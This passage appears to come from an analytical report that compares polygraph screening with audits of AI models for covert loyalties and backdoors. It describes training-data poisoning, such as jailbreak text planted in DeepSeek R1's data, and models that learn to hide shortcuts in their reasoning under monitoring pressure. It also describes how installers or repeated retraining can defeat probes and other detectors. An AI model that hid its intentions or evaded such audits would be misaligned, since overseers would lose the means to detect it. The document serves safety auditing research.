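All these calculations need a base rate. The Council could at least suggest rough limits for people. It counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. The Council thought the base rate of major threats in the security agencies would be far below 1%, even if the true number were ten times the number publicly reported. It expected a much higher rate for lesser offences, such as telling a partner something classified. The base rate therefore depends on what counts as disloyalty, in models as well as people. Fine-tunes that quietly recommend their maker's products may be much more common than ones that serve a foreign intelligence service.

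AI models have no comparable history of known cases. Lamerton and Roger argue that well-resourced actors have growing reasons to influence models covertly, but they created their secretly loyal models, the first of their kind, in a laboratory. Experiments like theirs can show that tampering is possible, but not how often it happens.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, approach the question through the people who might tamper with a model and their reasons. They give their estimates in words rather than numbers:

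- They consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though an attack on an American company could bring retaliation.
- They rate employees of AI companies as moderately likely. Employees have access and know where monitoring is weak, but risk prison. Executives may be a greater danger because they can often override security controls.
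- They also rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, because they have less money and skill.
- They don't treat ordinary criminals as a leading threat, because ransomware and stolen data offer easier profits.

They also include AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors, but don't rank them in the same way.

This ranking describes who might attack, so it can't by itself give a base rate, which is the share of models that are disloyal. To estimate that share, an auditor would also have to know how many attacks succeed and which models they hit. A state would presumably prefer a widely used frontier model to an obscure fine-tune, but the frontier model should also be better defended.

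The one real case that Banerjee and Aarne describe is little help in estimating the base rate of disloyalty. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then exploit that text to get round the model's safety rules. This shows that an outsider can install a backdoor in a major model, but the backdoor did not make DeepSeek R1 loyal to Pliny or anyone else. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time could not yet scheme for an attacker without a trigger, but might soon be able to. If they are right, the base rate for broad loyalties could rise quickly, and past cases would be a poor guide to it.

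Some researchers borrow a base rate from elsewhere. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict a model's misconduct, uses 8%, the rate at which users send malicious requests, and states that this is not the rate at which models misbehave. *StepShield* (2026) evaluates a monitor that catches 95.4% of rogue agents and flags 5.6% of innocent ones. At the 8.1% base rate in its test set, which the paper calls realistic, about 60% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If one agent in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% would be, so whether the monitor looks useful depends largely on the choice of base rate.

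One might hope to estimate the base rate from the detector's own results. If a share q of all models fails, then q = sb + f(1 − b), which gives

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose 110 of 10,000 models fail a test with a sensitivity of 99%. If the false positive rate is exactly 1%, about ten of the 10,000 are disloyal. If it is 0.9%, about 20 are, and if it is 1.1%, none are. To estimate the number of disloyal models this way, an auditor would have to know the false positive rate far more precisely than it can be measured with Bulut's 320 clean models. For now, auditors should report the positive predictive value for a range of base rates.

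### Suspects, and the cost of missing one

An auditor seldom picks a model at random. A company may have bought the model from an unknown contractor, or found that someone had accessed its training system without permission. Such a model is more like a suspect than a randomly chosen employee. The Council described a similar case between these two, which it called focused screening. Its example was the detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizeable proportion of whom may have belonged to al-Qaeda.

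This argument is strong. If one in ten models from a doubtful source were disloyal, 92% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct. With the rates Bulut measured, 81% would be correct, provided the models had the kind of backdoor the detector can find.

But the suspicion has to rest on something that makes disloyalty more likely. An unexplained change to the training data probably qualifies, while a developer's nationality may justify much less suspicion than an auditor assumes. A model from an unfamiliar source is also more likely to have an unusual training history, which is what made Khilar's detector flag clean models. The false positive rate may therefore rise along with the base rate and cancel out some of the benefit.

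Another reply to the base-rate problem is that the false alarms are worth the trouble, because a disloyal model could probably do more damage than a single spy. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding agent, which then plants subtle security flaws in American software. The developer doesn't find out for nine months. By then banks, defence contractors and government agencies have all used the agent, and nobody can tell which of its code is safe.

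The arithmetic supports this reply up to a point. Investigating every flag is worthwhile if (1 + index) times the cost of one investigation is less than the harm prevented by each discovery. With an index of 10 and a cost of $1 million per investigation, finding each disloyal model would cost $11 million, which is tiny compared with the damage in that scenario. With an index of 200, it would cost $201 million, which might still be well worth paying for a frontier model but would be unreasonable for a fine-tune with a few dozen users.

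False accusations also do less harm when the accused is a model. A failed polygraph may end a loyal scientist's career. Wrongly flagging an innocent model may force its developer to delay a release, but does the model no obvious harm. All of this holds only if investigators can tell the disloyal model from the ten innocent ones flagged with it. If they can't, the developer has to withdraw all eleven or risk leaving the disloyal one in use.

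## Can the subject defeat the test?

Spies have good reason to learn how to pass a polygraph, and a foreign intelligence service could teach them how. A countermeasure is anything a subject does to make a test return the wrong answer. The National Research Council's median AUROC of 0.86 came from experiments on people not trained in countermeasures, so it is a poor guide to how well the polygraph would detect a trained spy.

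### Two reactions, two weaknesses

The verdict of a comparison question test depends on the difference

D = R − C,

where R is the strength of the reaction to the question about the crime and C is the strength of the reaction to the comparison question. The examiner reads a clearly positive D as deception and a clearly negative one as truthfulness. Suppose a guilty person would normally have R = 8 and C = 5, so that D is 3. That person passes if R falls to 2, but also if R stays at 8 and C rises to 11, because D is −3 in both cases.

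The comparison protects innocent people who react strongly to every question, but it also gives a guilty person a second quantity to change.

Changing every reaction in the same way doesn't help. If R and C both halve, D is 1.5 and still points to deception. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) notes that someone who suppresses or exaggerates all their reactions will at worst get an inconclusive result. To pass, a guilty person has to reverse the difference. Most of the physical methods the Council reviewed seem designed to do this by raising C. The Council found no study that had investigated the common belief that countermeasures can't lower R.

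### Drugs, mental methods and physical methods

The few experiments on drugs mostly found no effect. In a small study from 1981, a tranquilliser made guilty students harder to detect with a concealed information test. When Iacono and colleagues tested the same drug at the same dose in 1992, along with two others, none made a significant difference. Being drunk during the mock crime made people harder to detect in one study but not in another. The Council thought that the evidence pointed to little or no effect, but that researchers had tested too few drugs on too few people to be sure.

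Mental methods, in which subjects direct their thoughts during the test, gave mixed results. Two studies found that they reduced the polygraph's accuracy and two found only weak effects. Another found that hypnotic suggestion before the test didn't work.

Training produced much larger effects. In a series of experiments, Charles Honts and his colleagues briefly trained guilty volunteers to use small bodily actions, sometimes combined with mental methods, and the polygraph became much less likely to catch them. Honts later defended the polygraph against Iacono's criticisms, so he had no obvious motive to make it look weak.

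Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general community, 20 innocent and 100 guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty subjects to beat the test with either a physical or a mental method. About half of the trained subjects succeeded, and the physical and mental methods worked equally well. With 80 trained subjects, chance could move that share by about 11 percentage points in either direction, but even the lower figure would be a serious failure rate.

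*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (Honts, Devitt and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar weakness in the concealed information test. In this smaller experiment, with 40 people, the physical method reduced accuracy more than the mental one. The Council thought that physical methods were generally more effective and that a combination was probably best.

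If training halved the number of spies the polygraph catches, a positive result would also be weaker evidence that someone is a spy. In the Council's imaginary workforce, the suspicious threshold would catch four spies instead of eight but fail just as many loyal employees, so about one flagged person in 400 would be a spy instead of one in 200.

### Attempts without training

People who invent their own countermeasures seem to gain nothing. In a 1988 experiment, 65% of the guilty volunteers reported trying countermeasures, and none of them passed. In another study, volunteers received detailed information about the test and possible countermeasures but no expert coaching. According to Honts and colleagues, this had no effect either.

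Their own experiment in 2001 had 192 volunteers, half of whom stole an envelope containing $1. Afterwards, 90% of the guilty volunteers and 46% of the innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure. The definition of a countermeasure was broad and included telling oneself that the theft was only part of a study. Guilty volunteers who had tried something scored no better than those who hadn't.

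Innocent volunteers who had tried countermeasures averaged −3.91 on a scale where positive numbers indicate truthfulness, while the other innocent volunteers averaged 4.55. Honts and colleagues concluded that the countermeasures backfired, but the volunteers had chosen whether to try them. Nervous people may have been more likely both to try them and to react strongly to the accusation. The researchers also asked about countermeasures in the same debriefing in which volunteers learned their results, so some may have remembered an attempt only because they had failed the test.

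### Can examiners spot a countermeasure?

Examiners commonly claim that they can detect countermeasures, but the experiments give little support for this. Honts and colleagues had three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute rate how likely each volunteer was to have used a countermeasure. The average correlation between their ratings and what the volunteers reported was −0.01, which is no better than guessing. The instructors also agreed poorly with each other. The 1994 experiment also found trained countermeasures hard to detect, whether by watching the subject or with instruments. The Council mentioned some evidence that motion sensors can detect certain physical methods, but none that examiners can detect mental ones.

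These mistakes matter because examiners have often treated countermeasures as an admission of guilt. In 1999 an examiner from the Ohio State Highway Patrol testified that people use them for only one reason, "to cover deception". The three instructors identified countermeasures 44 times in all, and in 21 of those cases the volunteer had not committed the theft the test was about.

Perfect detection of countermeasures wouldn't solve this problem in a screening programme. If just 1% of the loyal employees in the Council's example tried countermeasures, that would be about 100 people, compared with only ten spies. Even so, several agencies told the Council that they may treat someone they judge to be using countermeasures as if that person had failed the test.

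### How much the experiments can establish

All the countermeasure studies that the Council reviewed used mock crimes, and in most of them the examiners were researchers or their assistants. Volunteers had little to gain by passing, with a bonus of only $1 in the 2001 experiment. Most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues, and the Council wanted other laboratories to confirm it.

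The studies also did not establish how countermeasures work. Researchers usually recorded whether a trained subject passed, but did not check whether the training had changed the intended bodily response. The 1994 experiment found the strongest effects in the cardiovascular measurements, while other studies found that mental methods worked mainly through skin conductance. Nobody has explained the difference.

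The Council found no research on people with both extensive training and a strong motive to pass, the people a security agency most needs to catch. Such a person might do better than volunteers who had only a brief lesson, because they have practiced for months, or worse, because their career is at stake and they face a skilled interrogator. The Council suspected that classified studies existed, but nobody told it of any.

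### Who could make a model pass?

A person who wants to beat the polygraph has to do something during the test, even if someone else taught them how. A disloyal AI model might pass without doing anything deliberate, because other people can change it before the auditor ever sees it. There are three possible sources of evasion:

| Source of evasion | When it happens | Must the model know about the test? | Is practice against the detector possible? |
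|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | During the test | Yes | Usually not |
| Whoever installed the loyalty | Before the audit | No | Yes, if they can get a copy of the detector |
| Unintended training pressure | During training | No | Yes, if the detector's results influence training |

To evade a probe without help, a model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to pass it, and control its own activations well enough to change the result. It would also have to keep doing its ordinary work competently, since a sudden drop in performance would attract attention.

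Someone who installs a covert allegiance in a model is most like an intelligence service that coaches its agent to pass a polygraph. The service can only advise its agent, but the installer can alter the model directly, discard versions that fail the test and release one that passes. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find.

Training can make a model defeat the test even if neither the model nor its developer intends to deceive anyone. This has no close parallel in polygraph testing. Suppose a detector flags a model, and the developer keeps adjusting the training and retesting until the detector no longer flags it. The final version may have lost its loyalty, or it may have kept the loyalty and lost only the signal that the detector measures.

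Repeated testing makes the second outcome more likely than it sounds. Suppose the adjustments never remove the loyalty and the detector misses 5% of disloyal models. If its errors on different versions were unrelated, the chance that at least one of 20 versions would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer would then release a version that passed but was still disloyal.

### Google's accidental penalty

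Developers often read a different kind of evidence, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, to find out whether the model is taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described unintended pressure on this reasoning in one small training run, where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to it.

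*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took that were missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

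If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total had risen.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

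This case concerns written reasoning, not activations. A penalty on certain words teaches a model to avoid those words, but the activations that a probe reads might still have revealed the shortcuts. Nobody reported testing this. A closer parallel for a probe would be a training run in which the probe's score affected the reward.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reported that Anthropic had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to training pressure in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company, and Redwood thought it significantly reduced confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal bad intentions.

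The damage may not always be large. OpenAI found that some AI graders used in training had been able to read the reasoning of its recent models, but argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI had earlier tested the effects of applying this pressure on purpose. *CoT Monitoring*, its 2025 paper, found that including a monitor's judgment of the written reasoning in the training reward could make models more capable and better behaved when the pressure was low. Under stronger pressure, the models kept taking shortcuts but learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions. The amount of pressure may therefore explain why some accidents do more harm than others, though the three companies' cases differ in too many ways to confirm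 this.

Research from 2025 and 2026, including *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026), has found that white-box detectors can be misled too.

### Protecting a detector

The most direct protection is to keep the detector out of training, so that its scores never affect the reward. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers who train against the tool they use to understand a model will soon be unable to tell what the model is doing. Google cited its own case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

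The rule has a drawback, because a good detector could help to train honest models. Researchers at FAR.AI have studied this use. A developer could train with one detector and audit with another, although the audit would be less independent if both relied on the same signal. The rule also has to cover informal decisions. A team that never puts a probe's score into the reward, but keeps adjusting its training until the probe stops flagging the model, is still training against the probe.

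Auditors should also keep some tests private. An installer can check a model against any public detector, so passing one is weak evidence that a careful installer has not given the model a covert allegiance. A test the installer has never seen is harder to prepare for, but it loses some of this advantage each time the auditor reveals a result and the developer changes the model in response.

However, secrecy makes a test harder to check. The Council expected classified research on countermeasures to be less reliable than open research, because outsiders can't review or repeat it. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing how a type of detector works and how accurate it is, while keeping their specific questions and texts private.

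Finally, researchers should report accuracy separately for subjects that resist. Suppose a detector catches 90% of disloyal models that don't resist and 40% of those that do. If one in ten of the disloyal test models resists, the overall sensitivity is 85%, which looks respectable but is more than double the rate for the models that matter most. Existing scores for trained lies don't provide this separate figure, because the AI Security Institute's 13 model organisms were trained to lie to users but not to evade a detector.

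### What if the model can't practise?

Defenders of white-box detectors can reply that a disloyal model will probably never have access to the detector. A person can feel their heart race and practise on a borrowed polygraph, but a model in an ordinary conversation doesn't receive its score from a probe and may not know the probe exists. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment allowed repeated attempts with feedback from the auditor, while a real disloyal model would probably have to succeed without feedback. They also expect an auditor who combines many questions and several methods to be harder to mislead, because the auditor could look for inconsistencies.

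The polygraph experiments offer some support for this reply. Guilty volunteers who improvised ways to beat the test gained nothing, but about half of those with expert training passed. If the same is true of models, a model that has to improvise may be a much smaller threat than the experiments with feedback suggest.

But the reply only covers evasion by the model. An installer with a copy of the detector can prepare the model to evade it before release, and a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes can do the same by accident. The model doesn't need to know in either case that anyone will test it.

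## Is it easier to detect specific hidden knowledge than lying?

An examiner testing for lies can mistake fear or anger for deception, whereas the concealed information test checks only whether a person recognizes a particular detail. An auditor might hope to use the same idea to find out whom a model serves.

### Six questions about a stolen ring

Suppose someone stole a ring from a shop, and the police kept the details out of the news. An examiner writes six questions about details such as what the thief took, when, and how the thief got in. Each question has five possible answers, such as a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch and a ring for the stolen item. All five should seem equally likely to someone who knows nothing about the theft.

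Such a person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the true answer to any one question. If reactions to different questions are unrelated, the chance of doing so on all six is

(1/5)⁶ = 1/15,625,

or about 0.006%. But a real thief may have forgotten some details, so an examiner who insisted on six out of six would miss most thieves. The table shows the trade-off for a thief who reacts most strongly to the true answer 70% of the time:

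| True answers that must draw the strongest reaction | Ignorant people who fail | Thieves who fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 | 9.9% | 93% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 1.7% | 74% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 0.16% | 42% |
| All 6 | 0.006% | 12% |

The examiner can calculate the middle column before testing anyone. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) points out that the risk to an innocent person depends only on the number of questions and answers, provided the details haven't leaked. The examiner can't calculate this risk in advance for the comparison question test.

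The psychologist Aldert Vrij made a similar case in CREST's podcast debate *The Polygraph*, calling the concealed information test the best polygraph test available. In a comparison question test, by contrast, the examiner has to guess which past misdeed an examinee will want to deny.

The calculation fails if one answer stands out for an innocent person, who may react to "watch" after just buying one, or to "ring" after hearing about the theft. In two of the experiments Ben-Shakhar reviewed, tests given right after the mock crime could not distinguish innocent volunteers who had learned the details from guilty ones. After a delay, these innocent volunteers reacted less because they had forgotten more of the details than the guilty ones had.

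### Fewer false accusations, more misses

Detecting specific hidden knowledge has only a small overall advantage in accuracy over detecting lying, if any. The National Research Council found a median AUROC of 0.88 across 13 sets of results for the concealed information test and 0.85 across 37 sets for the comparison question test. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages were closer together than the medians. The Council called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

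*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) cites a later meta-analysis with AUROCs of 0.848 for skin conductance, 0.770 for respiration and 0.735 for heart rate, each used alone. In an experiment with 152 volunteers, combining four measurements gave an AUROC of 0.92.

The test's errors are mostly misses. An earlier review of laboratory studies found that, on average, the test wrongly flagged 4.1% of innocent people and missed 19.4% of guilty ones. Ben-Shakhar knew of only two published field studies, both based on Israeli police cases. In these, the test wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. A better-run test might miss fewer, because the examiners had asked each suspect only two or so questions, straight after a comparison question test that may have dulled the suspects' reactions.

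Japan has far more experience with the test than any other country. About 100 examiners there use it in roughly 5,000 cases a year, and they no longer use the comparison question test. They typically ask four to seven questions and repeat each several times. Before starting, they show the examinee every answer option, replace any that causes concern, and drop a question if the examinee admits to knowing the correct answer.

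All this practice has produced little evidence of accuracy in the field. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes one set of Japanese cases, involving 38 people who later turned out to have known the true answers. Each measurement alone detected this knowledge on 26% to 53% of the questions. Examiners combine several measurements in practice, which should help. The data included no innocent people, so they cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate.

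### When the examiner doesn't know the answer

To write the questions, an examiner has to know details that the culprit would remember and an innocent person would not know, so the test can't be used for screening. By one estimate, which assumed that a test needs at least four questions, the FBI could have used it in only 13.1% of its polygraph cases. Ben-Shakhar doubts that this explains why American examiners avoid the test, since the Japanese police use it routinely. Training may also matter, as only five of 20 certified American polygraph schools formally taught the test.

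Japanese examiners partly avoid the need to know the answer by using a "searching" version of the test. If a woman is missing, they may ask whether she is in City A, B, C, D or E. If City C produces a distinctive reaction, the police know to look there first.

This version needs a stricter threshold. One of the five answers will always draw the strongest reaction, even from someone who knows nothing, so the examiner has to be sure that the strongest is unusually strong. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka measured how far the average reaction to one answer exceeded the average reaction to the others, in standard deviations (a measure of how much reactions vary). They then analysed the same 152 volunteers in both ways:

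| | Examiner knows the true answer | Examiner doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference needed to conclude that the person recognises an answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Inconclusive results | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| Knowledgeable people detected, leaving out inconclusive results | 89.1% | 63.9% |

Neither version wrongly flagged anyone who lacked the knowledge, but the researchers chose the thresholds using these same volunteers, so both versions would probably make some errors on new subjects.

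It can also be easier to tell that someone knows something than to find out what they know. Ben-Shakhar describes an experiment that used a searching test based on brain waves on volunteers, some of whom had planned a mock terrorist attack. The test detected 10 of the 12 planners and flagged no innocent volunteers, but it identified only 21 of the 36 details.

If the true answer isn't on the list, the test can't find it. Matsuda and colleagues stress in their 2012 review that a lack of reaction means only that the person doesn't recognise any of the listed answers.

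### Auditing a model with and without a name

Lamerton and Roger found a similar limit when they audited their secretly loyal models. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge and tried five black-box techniques that used prompts written in advance. The auditor could:

- ask the model about its loyalty directly
- write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue
- write the beginning of a supposedly private note in which the model plans its answer
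- drop the chat format and have the model continue a sentence about its loyalty
- let the model write both sides of a conversation.

For each model and level of knowledge, they made 30 attempts with each technique. The table gives the best result that any technique achieved on any of the three main models:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
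| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal's name | 17% |
| 5 | Everything above | 33% |

Auditors made 1,350 attempts on these models at the first three levels and never detected the loyalty. The third level is the most revealing, because those auditors knew what kind of user and request would activate the loyalty but still couldn't discover whom it served. Even when auditors were given the name, the 17% came from one technique on one model. Across all five techniques, the detection rate at that level was 3% to 6% for each model.

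A real auditor might also have trouble recognising when a model has revealed its real loyalty. Models under pressure often invent secret objectives, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the loyalty they had installed. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and the researchers rejected 35 after reading them, which they could do because they knew the real loyalty.

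They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At the fifth level, it played the politician's angry supporters, who wanted to take extreme action. After acquiring the loyalty, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of 20 audits. The original version, without the loyalty, gave them in 70%, evidently because it was willing to go along with extreme requests no matter who benefited. An auditor who saw only those conversations would have had more reason to suspect the original version.

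This problem did not arise with the prewritten prompts, which produced no verified detections on any of the untrained models. But because it can arise, an auditor needs something like the false answers in a concealed information test. Lamerton and Roger tried this by repeating the prewritten audit of their middle-sized model with four other politicians' names. The true principal's name produced loyal answers in nine of 50 attempts (18%), and each of the other names did so in two to four (4% to 8%). The gap between nine and four could easily be due to chance, although it is encouraging that all four other names scored lower.

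The comparison worked only when the auditor also knew the activation conditions. When the auditor knew only the name, Petri's scores for the true principal and the alternatives did not differ meaningfully.

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could try every combination of the two, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 100 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical without some way to narrow it down.

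Auditors don't always need to know what they are looking for. *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing tools, cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered, without being told, that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting the way training scored its answers. Auditors would have much less to find if a model's loyalty appeared only when a certain kind of user asked for a certain kind of help.

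### Secrets inside the model

Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but suggested that these might succeed where their own methods had failed. The closest evidence comes from models trained to keep simpler secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but refused to reveal the instruction. The third had information about the user's gender but denied having it.

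The auditor was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. It received one exchange with the secretive model and information from inside that model. Some of this information came from the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at a middle layer into the words that score highest there. The rest came from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that researchers can try to label, such as "references to women".

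On ordinary prompts, both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original models, which had no secrets. This generally didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came mainly from the secrets, which is good evidence that white-box methods can expose knowledge a model doesn't put into words.

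The methods did less well when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little sign of it. In a polygraph test, by contrast, the examiner names the true answer aloud, which gives the examinee something to recognise. An auditor may do better by giving the model a task that requires the secret than by asking about it.

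Simple black-box methods worked better overall. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender. The secret word was much harder to extract this way.

The researchers also found that an earlier version of their experiment had been too easy. They had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the activations and let white-box methods do unrealistically well on the secret word. The final version mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples. A loyalty installed among large amounts of ordinary training could leave even fainter traces.

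Newer tools are better at reading activations but far from reliable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One of them identified the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), training an oracle specifically on secretive models may cause it to miss the concept it is supposed to report.

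In all these experiments, the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than determining whether a model is hiding anything at all.

### Secrets that no experimenter planted

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on censored Chinese models before Hollinsworth and colleagues did. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they evidently had at least some of the knowledge they had been trained to withhold.

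The team trained probes on pairs of identical statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One copy followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. A probe trained this way also helped to distinguish false answers from true ones on censored subjects, where there was no instruction to lie. This suggests that the probe had learned something about falsehood itself, rather than only how to detect the instruction.

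A simpler method did as well or better. The team showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. The models' verdicts were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. The probes came close to this standard on the smaller Qwen model but fell short on the larger one, though they needed much less computation.

Recovering the withheld facts was a different task from spotting false answers. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers normally included 26% of the facts on the team's list. This rose to 73% after further training on examples of honest behaviour, none of which concerned the censored subjects, but no method removed every falsehood. Sparse autoencoders helped little because most of their features only reflected words already in the text.

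This is stronger evidence than the secret-word experiments, because the concealment came from the developers' own training. But it still leaves out the hardest part of an audit for loyalty, which is working out what to ask about. Casademunt and colleagues knew in advance that the models censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and they chose questions the models tended to answer falsely.

### Testing a list of possible principals

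A searching test for models could start with a list of possible principals and compare the model's internal response to each. This test is hypothetical, but existing research suggests what it would need.

The auditor would first list people, companies and states that might have influenced the model, then write scenarios in which only the name changes. In one, a user might ask whether to publish documents that would damage a certain politician. For each name, the auditor would record an internal measurement, such as a probe's score for deception or how much the activations change when that name replaces another. Averaging these measurements over many scenarios would give each candidate a score.

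The scenarios should vary. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka cite a polygraph experiment in which 12 different questions worked much better than one question repeated 12 times. The scenarios should also give the model a chance to act for the candidate, since a model can recognise a candidate's name without being loyal to that candidate.

Polygraph researchers tried to solve the same problem by asking suspects what they did instead of what they knew. In one experiment, this reduced false positives among innocent people who had learned details of the crime, but about half of them still failed. Another experiment found no benefit.

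The alternatives have to resemble the candidate closely. For a senator, they might be other senators from the same party who receive similar news coverage. But a model's loyalty can extend to similar people. In a less selective version of one of Lamerton and Roger's models, the loyalty appeared in nine of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. The politicians most affected were those who resembled the true principal. A model that responds unusually to one senator may therefore be loyal to a similar one instead.

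The auditor must also correct for how famous each candidate is. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found that a measure of the models' activations separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.971. With the smaller model's tokenizer, the number of tokens in an athlete's name also separated the two groups to some extent (AUROC 0.694), so the auditor should match candidates on token count too.

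No single correction will suit every model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models on 1,440 Polish people, places and other subjects. Probes distinguished real subjects from invented ones in all four model families. In the two families adapted to Polish, probe scores also rose with a subject's popularity, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other two, the correlation was at most 0.11.

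One way to make the correction is to fit a line that predicts a candidate's score from their fame. If r is the candidate's actual score and f is a measure of fame, the corrected score is

z = (r − (a + b × f)) / s,

where a and b define the line and s is the typical distance of the matched alternatives from it. Suppose a president scores 9.0 and a little-known governor scores 5.0. If the line predicts 8.6 for the president and 3.2 for the governor, and s is 0.5, the president's z is 0.8 and the governor's is 3.6. The raw scores point to the president, but the governor's is the one that needs explaining.

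Finally, the threshold has to account for the number of candidates, as it does in a searching polygraph test. If corrected scores follow a bell curve, a z above 2.3 occurs by chance about 1% of the time. But with 200 unrelated candidates, there is an 87% chance that at least one will exceed 2.3 even if the model has no loyalty. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of about 3.5, which the governor would only just exceed.

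Even then, the result might have an innocent cause. A model may respond unusually to its developer's chief executive because it has learned who made it, as Grok 4 apparently did with Musk.

Reading activations would make it practical to test a long list of candidates. With 200 candidates and 50 scenarios, the model would have to process 10,000 short texts, which is far less work than holding 20 conversations for each combination. But a narrow loyalty may leave no trace unless the scenario also meets its activation conditions. One reason for concern is that the probe caught almost none of the false denials that the FAR.AI model promoting Bird Labs gave to free users. If each of the 50 scenarios represents a different possible condition, the auditor has to test all 10,000 combinations separately instead of averaging over the scenarios. The threshold then rises from about 3.5 to about 4.4, and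 the governor's score falls below it.

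## What can be tested in a model that cannot be tested in a person?

Checking a list of possible principals one by one still resembles a polygraph test. But an auditor can also do things to a model that no examiner can do to a person, and each of them addresses a weakness of the polygraph:

| What an auditor can do | Polygraph weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run tests on identical copies | Taking one test changes how a person reacts to the next |
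| Change only the name of the beneficiary | The comparison question differs from the accusation in several ways at once |
| Compare the suspect model with a clean twin | Nobody knows how the same person would react if innocent |
| Alter the activations and watch the behaviour | A reaction may accompany a lie without having anything to do with it |
| Read the training data | Investigators often can't establish the truth without a confession |

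A clean twin is a model trained in the same way as the suspect, but without the loyalty.

### Copies and changed names

Someone who takes a second polygraph test remembers the first. Their reactions may have faded with repetition, or a hostile interview may have made them more nervous. A new copy of a model has no memory of earlier tests, so an auditor can ask each of 1,000 copies a different question without one answer affecting another. Several teams can also examine the same model separately, so that one team's suspicions don't influence another's results. Copying doesn't remove errors that all the copies share, however.

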